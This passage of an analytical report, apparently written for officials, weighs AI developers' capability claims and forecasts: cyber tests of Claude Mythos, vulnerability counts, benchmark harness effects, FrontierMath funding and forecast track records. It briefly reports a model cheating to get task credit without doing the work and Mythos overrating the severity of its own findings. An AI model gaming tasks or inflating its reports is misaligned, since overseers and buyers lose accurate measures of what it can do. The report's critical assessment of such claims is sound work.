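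Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, examined the comparison in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch gave two reasons for the apparent tie between the models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the tests were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

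Developers supplied some of the scores in Epoch's index, including those for one of the tests on which Mythos gained most, so the index is only partly independent. It also provides little evidence about *finding* flaws, the skill Schneier was writing about, and Epoch thought Mythos's gain in that skill was unclear.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos from the start and published results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It began with puzzles that require a model to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. On the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

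AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that Mythos had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

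In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, since each version had only ten attempts. But no model had finished Cooling Tower before, so the newer version was probably better.

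AISI's first test understated the product. The institute designed, ran and reported the test itself, but it could only test the version Anthropic supplied, which turned out to be weaker than a later one. Suspicious readers usually worry about the opposite, that a vendor will give testers an unusually strong version.

In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. AISI would not say whether they marked a faster one, partly because its tests could no longer measure the two models well. It had only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

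AISI's test networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks if it was first given access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The journalist Tom Quinn took this to mean that the jury was "still out" on the threat Anthropic described. That is a fair summary of the danger to real companies, though AISI also confirmed that Mythos was a step up from earlier models.

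Two later tests added some defences. The consulting firm Booz Allen ran several models against a defended network and judged their progress from the network's logs instead of the models' accounts. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, only Mythos reached the end, but the ranking disappeared once the models had some inexpensive extra software. Mythos may therefore have been the best model when unaided but given a well-equipped attacker little advantage over one using a rival model.

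In December AISI reported on a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI reported no result for Mythos, Anthropic's April model, so the test doesn't show whether Mythos could have solved Zero Energy.

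Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) listed three caveats to this result: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quoted Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

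### Counting the flaws

On 22 May, about halfway through the 90 days, Anthropic published its promised report. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They had judged 90.6 per cent to be real and 62.4 per cent, or 1,094, to be both real and high or critical in severity.

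The claim of "thousands" was still an extrapolation, though now from a much larger sample. For the total in open-source software to reach 2,000, about one in five of the 4,450 unreviewed flaws would have to be severe. Among the reviewed flaws, the rate was 62 per cent. Echo, a software security company whose analysis Help Net Security reported, warned that the reviewed flaws were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate among the rest may well be lower. But it seems unlikely to be below 20 per cent, as it would have to be for the claim to fail.

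Mythos overstated how serious its findings were. By late May, 27 of them had official catalogue numbers. Mythos had rated eight of the 27 as critical, but only one was still rated critical after outside scoring and the maintainers' own judgement. The outsiders rated 17 as high or critical, compared with Mythos's 23. Later in the year, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for the findings in the public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

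Maintainers may have some reason to play down flaws in their own software, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. But all these comparisons imply that many of the severe ratings, from roughly a quarter to nearly a half, were too high. An official who had heard Anthropic's number in April and cut it by 40 per cent would have been about right. Agreement was near-perfect on the first 198 reports but lower in the larger sample, though Anthropic itself published the less flattering figure.

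By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws found by Mythos and other Claude models. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2 per cent. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had repaired only 629. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The company also lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

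Garrity's own count from the ledger was less favorable. Of 7,349 entries, he found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawals and only 217 repairs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). His repair count doesn't match Anthropic's 629, and he had complained of a similar mismatch earlier in the year. The shortage of repairs is weak evidence against the model, since volunteers have to write most of them and Anthropic says some have asked it to slow down. The mismatched totals are better evidence of poor record-keeping at the company.

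The hardest test of whether Mythos finds flaws that other tools miss was curl, a widely used program for transferring data that many other tools had already searched. In the spring, Mythos reported five flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, confirmed one, of low severity, and said he saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. By November he had analysed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent him. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

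According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In April, flyingpenguin wrote that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. That was apparently right at the time, but it was no longer a good objection by the end of May.

Epoch AI thought money might explain much of the increase. Anthropic had given its partners and other participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they probably searched for flaws far more thoroughly than before. Among 21 organisations Epoch followed, newly published severe flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Either a better model or an old model with a bigger budget would produce such a rise, and nobody has published a comparison of the two on equal budgets.

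### Which claims survived

Outsiders confirmed that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits and in carrying out long attacks on weakly defended networks, and that most of the flaws they reviewed were real. They have not settled whether it finds flaws better than other models for the same money, or whether it could break into a well-defended company. The comparison with "all but the most skilled humans" rests mostly on opinion. According to Epoch, Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, but nobody seems to have tested Mythos against a ranked group of them.

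Someone who dismissed the announcement in April would have expected Mythos to fail AISI's network, as every earlier model had, and would have seen little reason to repair her own systems faster. She would have been right to distrust the severity ratings, and curl's experience would have given her a good argument for months. But she would have been wrong to treat the missing numbers as a sign that the capability was missing. A reader who followed Newport and waited for outside verification would have had to change her mind before the end of April.

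### Scores that depend on the set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player must work out the rules by trying things. Humans can solve all of them. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, no model it had measured scored above 0.5 per cent. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure how good the model is.

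ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and a test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. Both scores are genuine. A customer who can use those features may care more about the higher score, but someone comparing models needs the lower one, because the other models were tested with the same software. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30 per cent in July, so even Astra's lower score was a very large gain. OpenAI's claim was true of the model together with its software. ARC Prize said it was not calling Astra a general intelligence.

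The non-profit METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled human would need. In June 2026, METR reported that Sol's time horizon could be anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by getting credit for a task without really doing it.

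Even METR, an outside evaluator, could not produce one trustworthy number. Counting cheating as success gives the high figure of 270 hours, which no buyer should want, since a buyer wants the work done. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a model that found a shortcut might have been able to complete the task honestly. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a vendor quoted 270 hours, an official would need to know about the cheating to make sense of the figure.

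The test can also be at fault. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's automated tests. OpenAI helped create it in 2024, and AI developers went on to quote their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 per cent (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

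These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. A bad test fails a model that solved the problem, while a model may pass on a problem it saw in training but couldn't otherwise have solved. Since nobody knows the size of each effect for each model, a buyer can't correct for them. OpenAI was criticising a test it had helped to build, which makes the audit more believable, although a vendor can also gain by retiring a test on which its rivals do well. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. A harder set, SWE-bench Pro, also contains flawed tasks.

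### When the vendor pays for the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored about 2 per cent. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some of the material.

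A company in this position can influence its score without falsifying anything. By paying for a mathematics test, it chooses mathematics as the subject to be tested. Even if it never trains on the problems, it can, unlike its rivals, use them to check its progress and choose training methods that raise its score. It also decides which version of its model to announce and how much computing power that version may use on each problem. Testing the model on problems the company has never seen guards against much of this, but only if the tester publishes those results separately.

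When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model also differed from the one announced. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But people who read the December announcement as a description of a product they could soon buy were led to expect a score more than twice as high.

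The later scores weaken the case for dismissing FrontierMath because of who paid for it. Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42 per cent of the problems. The errors had probably lowered the best models' scores, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong. In July 2025, the best model had solved about 5 per cent of the original problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4. The Chinese publication QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that Astra afterwards solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

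OpenAI's access to the problems remains a reason to discount the 97.6 per cent. The proper check is to compare OpenAI's results on the problems it had seen with its results on those it hadn't, and with the results of companies that had seen none. An official should put more weight on that comparison than on OpenAI's payment.

### Who made a discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. Reuters reported the announcement in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

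The dispute is about who deserves the credit, so repeating the laboratory work would not settle it. If Claude started from four years of somebody else's results, it may still have contributed a useful step, and "helped" would be accurate, but that would not show that Claude can make discoveries of this kind by itself. Finding out how much Claude added would require a record of what the group gave the model and what it produced. The Copenhagen researchers also have a stake in the dispute, since scientists depend on credit for their discoveries, so their account shouldn't automatically be preferred to Anthropic's.

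### Three types of error

Some of the disputed claims contained a wrong number, and others reported a real result from unusually favourable conditions. The conclusion in the enzyme announcement, at least as many people understood it, was broader than what happened justified.

| Claim or score | What a closer look showed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's ratings of its own findings: 23 of 27 severe | Outsiders rated 17 of 27 severe | Wrong number |
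| Mythos built exploits in 72.4% of Firefox attempts | 4.4% without two of the flaws, and the browser's other defences were absent | Favourable conditions |
| GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the neutral harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's features | Favourable conditions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is over 270 hours | 11 hours if cheating counts as failure | Wrong number |
| Models' scores on SWE-bench Verified | Faulty tests lowered some results and training on the problems may have raised others | Wrong number, direction unclear |
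| o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath | About 10% for the version OpenAI released | Favourable conditions |
| Claude discovered an enzyme system | A research group says it supplied four years of findings | Too broad a conclusion |

The 270-hour figure was METR's, not OpenAI's, so it belongs in the table only as an example of a number that a vendor could misuse. A reader of the Mythos announcement could also conclude too broadly that the model could break into any company, which Anthropic did not claim.

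Outsiders did not show in any of these cases that a developer had invented a result. That fits the evidence from drug trials, where sponsorship seemed to distort conclusions more than measurements. An official who asks only whether a score is true will miss what was wrong with three of the claims in the table, because a score obtained under favourable conditions is still true. She also has to ask what software was used with the model, what the test left out, and whether the version tested is the one for sale.

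These cases can't show how often developers exaggerate, because they are not a random sample of developers' claims. Journalists and researchers mostly check claims that are surprising or already disputed, and hardly anyone writes about a modest claim that turned out to be correct. This selection also hides errors in the other direction. AISI's first test of Mythos understated the model, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes a METR estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research that was higher than the company's own assessment implied. To measure the error rate, someone would have to draw claims at random from a year of system cards and repeat the tests.

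## Forecasts by AI developers and by outsiders

Testers could examine Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, but they can't check a forecast until its date arrives, and by then a buyer may have signed the contract. To judge how reliable a company's predictions are, an official has to look at its past ones, many of which are too vague to grade.

### What makes a forecast gradable

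A forecast is easiest to grade if it comes with a date, a measure and a judge named in advance. In 2024 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He gave a date but no measure. In *2025 in AI predictions*, one of her yearly reviews of such statements, Taylor judged the forecast mostly false but noted that the models' uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate.

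Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific on 10 March 2025. Answering a question about jobs, he said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant or what counted as code. Counting lines would give a script that a researcher runs once and deletes the same weight as a useful program of the same length.

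When the six months were up, the technology news site The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code but only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the low grade hardly suggests favouritism towards Anthropic.

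Amodei may have meant only his own company. That autumn, news articles reported that he had told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that AI was writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote that he thought the articles had summarised Amodei reasonably but that the claim was untrue.

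Three months later Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, announced that AI had written all of his own code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). One enthusiastic engineer can reach 100 per cent long before a whole company does. By Anthropic's count in May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code. Grossman's reasoning about sellers implies that a company that could have said "more than 90" would have said so. The forecast was therefore probably at least eight months late even at Anthropic, where one would expect it to come true early.

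Anthropic's biggest forecast was even harder to grade. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Greenblatt tried to make this testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He reasoned that such a system should be able to automate nearly all AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. By this test, the forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

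He put the chance of success at about 6 per cent. Anthropic had not given a probability, so he assumed it meant roughly 50 per cent. The missing number matters because one failure is strong evidence against a forecaster who claimed to be nearly sure, but only weak evidence against one who gave a 50 per cent chance, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 50 per cent predictions fail half the time.

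### How the developers' forecasts turned out

In the same conversation in March 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's models might reach a risk level called ASL-3 that year. Anthropic uses this level for models that could let an unskilled person do things with chemical or biological weapons that would otherwise take a specialist. Anthropic moved to ASL-3 in 2025, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes, but the company decides for itself when a model has reached the level.

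Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. If METR's time horizon is a fair measure, he was right, since METR's lowest estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June was 11 hours. However, the time horizon only requires a model to succeed half the time, and an employer who wants a reliable day's work might require a higher success rate.

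OpenAI's 2025 forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 looks modest beside later results. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof-checking software had verified them.

OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met its best-known target. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as an AI system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a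 skilled researcher days.

The definition includes no success rate and no limit on how much direction the humans may provide. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The tasks in the definition are longer, at a few days. Someone who supervises real interns may find this normal, but a buyer who pictured an assistant working alone for days would have expected more. A reader can't tell from OpenAI's declaration which of them is right.

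Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, acknowledged to Meta's staff on 2 July 2026 that AI agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months. Paul and Rozen reported his remarks for Reuters in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. Meta had published no dated forecast, but it had acted on the expectation of faster progress. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* explains that executives planned a reorganisation in January and February, when they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. In May Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce and moved about 7,000 people into AI teams.

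Zuckerberg's admission embarrassed him in front of employees who had just been through those layoffs, so it deserves more belief than a boast would. Its meaning is less clear, because Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, said afterwards that Zuckerberg had meant the whole industry's progress. Wang had a reason to say this, since otherwise the remark would mean that his own division had fallen behind. Zuckerberg also made a new forecast that Meta would see more tangible results within three to six months.

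| Forecast | Measure given | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | None | Mostly false | Taylor |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months | Share of code, but not whose | Missed, even at Anthropic | Redwood Research, Taylor |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | Share of code, but not whose | Missed at Anthropic, which reported over 80% after 14 months | Anthropic |
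| Amodei, March 2025: models may reach ASL-3 in 2025 | Anthropic's own risk levels | Met | Anthropic |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: models work alone for 8 hours by mid-2026 | Hours, but no success rate | Met at a 50% success rate | METR's tests |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI makes very small discoveries in 2026 | None | Met in mathematics | Proof checkers, reported by Planned Obsolescence |
| Altman, October 2025: AI research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI's definition | Declared met | OpenAI |
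| Meta's executives, early 2026: agents would speed up | None published | Missed by July | Zuckerberg |

Four of the eight forecasts came true, if one accepts OpenAI's word, and four did not. The ones that came true were mostly about what a model can do on a defined task. The two code forecasts and Meta's plans were about how much human work AI would take over, and Musk's forecast was broad enough to cover both.

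### Forecasters with less at stake

Outsiders can be wrong too, and their errors help show how much of the developers' error might come from the difficulty of the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying. The experts also disagreed a good deal, so their median forecast does not show the wide range of their views.

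In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

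A reader's comment under the institute's article makes this look a little less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points and GPT-5.2's score amounted to five correct answers. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two that no model had solved before. Still, the panel had expected the best single model to solve only about two. The institute had also found earlier that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

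Another group made more accurate forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, answered a survey about AI progress in the year ahead. Most had worked in AI or studied it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median answers with the results. The medians were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

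Some respondents had guessed that developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, because such scores invite scrutiny. Developers do have that motive, but discounting for it seems to have made the forecast worse. The respondents also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that year, and OpenAI raised it.

The same survey respondents underestimated the developers' revenue by almost half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even a corrected figure and the fastest growth that respondents commonly assumed would have given only about $19 billion. The respondents were unusually enthusiastic and still too pessimistic about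 sales, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies only ever overpromise.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It described AI companies fully automating coding and then reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. Early in 2026 the forecasters who wrote it graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected a score of 85 per cent on the SWE-bench Verified coding test by mid-2025, and the best was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. In July they raised their overall estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

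AI Futures Project graded its own work, as OpenAI did, but it published each prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, and by its grading the scenario looked too fast. Grading still required judgement, even for predictions with dates and numbers. Nearly half of the numerical predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. The scenario's graph of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete contained an error, so they compared actual progress with both the corrected and the published versions, and found that the pace was either 104 or 66 per cent of the prediction.

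*Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about AI's future, published ten predictions for 2026 in January of that year. Its author gave five of them about an 80 per cent chance of coming true by the end of the year, and the other five, which involved harder tasks, about a 20 per cent chance. If her probabilities were right, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true.

By mid-August, AI had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might, and several systems had solved every problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had probably also made a simple game, and its proofs had arguably met one of the harder targets. No AI had planned a wedding. The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which suit AI. Two AI models helped her with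 the grading, which is a reason for some caution about the close calls.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey | Too slow |
| Epoch AI's 421 respondents | 40% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Same respondents | 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
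| Same respondents | 62% on Cybench in 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| Same respondents | $16 billion revenue for three developers | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | Progress during 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace, later 75% | Too fast |
| Redwood Research | 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026, on the existing trend | At least 16 hours, reported by METR in May 2026 | Too slow |
| Planned Obsolescence | Ten tasks during 2026 | Arriving 30–50% faster | Too slow |

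Forecasts of general AI can't be checked yet, but forecasters can revise them. In July 2026, when METR's latest results were already public, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. Both dates had moved later over time, even though AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than forecast in the same period. These trends are consistent if high test scores translate into general ability more slowly than people used to assume.

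### Progress that developers measure themselves

A developer can also report how far it has automated its own research. This is a capability claim, since it concerns the present, but companies and commentators use it mainly to support forecasts of how fast AI will soon improve. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the work happens inside the company.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. It also found no sustained doubling in the speed of its progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of the time that research takes, AI now does that part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then take 74 per cent of the time,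 making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over half of the work to double the speed in this way.

Anthropic's code figure needs the same care. Using that kind of evidence, METR (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers by 2.33 to 2.66 times, assuming that it helps more with low-stakes code than with important code. But METR noted that the true value might be lower, because AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. Researchers may also be producing a lot of code that they would not have written before and that is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Anthropic's own system card for Mythos put the overall speed-up of its research "well short of" twofold.

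Before the 80 per cent figure appeared, Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar argument, guessing that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. In one Anthropic survey, the median estimate among technical staff was that AI made their coding about twice as fast. But when METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, using tools from early 2025, the developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about Claude today, but it is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

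OpenAI's report is more detailed and makes more modest claims in places. By mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The company warned that such numbers are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. As eWeek noted, the figure measures the work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers that agents could replace. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. The company's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power, so the increase can't all be credited to agents.

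OpenAI and the technology writer Ramez Naam interpret one of the company's charts differently. To make the chart, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI concluded that success rates had generally risen between January and July. Naam, in his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, read the results on real research tasks as flat. An outsider could perhaps settle the disagreement with the underlying records, but OpenAI has published only the chart and a description of its method.

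An official can treat 26 per cent and 3.1 days as reasonable evidence that developers now use AI heavily in research, but as weak evidence about when AI will be able to do research without people. Anthropic's failure to find a doubling is one of the most useful facts in either report, because the company could have attracted more attention by finding one.

The missing doubling also bears on Anthropic's forecast for early 2027. Greenblatt worked backwards from that date and estimated that the company's research engineers would have to be working almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and about 5 times as fast by September. Engineering is only part of research, so it could speed up that much without research as a whole doubling in speed. But it would be rather surprising if engineers became five times as fast while the company's overall pace hardly changed. The forecast was already unlikely when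 Greenblatt wrote, and Anthropic's own measurements make it look even less likely.

### What a constant discount would get right

Developers' misses were all in one direction, as an official would expect from companies that profit from high expectations, but this interest is not the only possible cause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to take jobs at AI companies. If so, developers' dates would be too early even if every developer were sincere. Either way, a buyer can adjust for the bias without deciding who was honest, as with Flyvbjerg's correction for rail projects.

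Outsiders erred in both directions, sometimes by more than the developers did. Amodei expected a wait of at most six months, but it lasted more than fourteen, even at his own company. The expert panel expected a score to take five years, and it arrived almost immediately. An official who used the panel's dates instead of the developers' would have made a larger error than Amodei's.

Suppose she had instead doubled the waiting time in every developer's forecast. She would have expected Amodei's 90 per cent by March 2026, which was closer to the truth but probably still too soon. She would have sensibly doubted Musk's forecast and Meta's plans. But she would have expected ASL-3 around October 2026, about 17 months after Anthropic reached it in May 2025, and full-day agents no earlier than 2027. Someone responsible for protecting networks or controlling dangerous materials would have lost months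 of preparation by discounting the forecasts relevant to her work.

She might do better with two discounts, a large one for forecasts of how much human work AI will replace and a small one or none for scores on defined tasks. This fits the eight forecasts in the first table. It also agrees with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. Revenue is an exception, because customers pay for useful things and they paid far more than the optimists expected.

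The rule also comes from the same few cases that seem to confirm it. The eight forecasts are not a random sample, since people remember bold predictions and collect them for lists, as Taylor points out about her own list. Even in a random sample of eight, four misses would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. Two of the four misses are versions of a single prediction about code, and in four of the eight cases the company or its chief judged whether the forecast had come true. If OpenAI had judged its research intern more strictly, the tally would have been five misses and three successes.

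Waiting will help only slowly, because many forecasts fall due years after they are made. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the eight main predictions of a much-discussed 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and could not yet settle four of them after two years. Amodei is little more precise about his own record. He told Patel in a 2026 interview that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin would be impressive for a forecast that spans a decade, but for a forecast of early 2027 it would cover both a system that is almost ready and one that won't arrive until 2029.

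## Independent checks in place of discounting

An official who doubts a vendor's claim can guess how much to discount it, or she can get evidence from someone who gains nothing from the answer. A check costs more than a guess, but it doesn't require her to know how biased the vendor is. After FCS, Congress moved in this direction by limiting what a lead systems integrator could profit from and strengthening the officials who check the armed services' cost estimates.

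### What Congress changed

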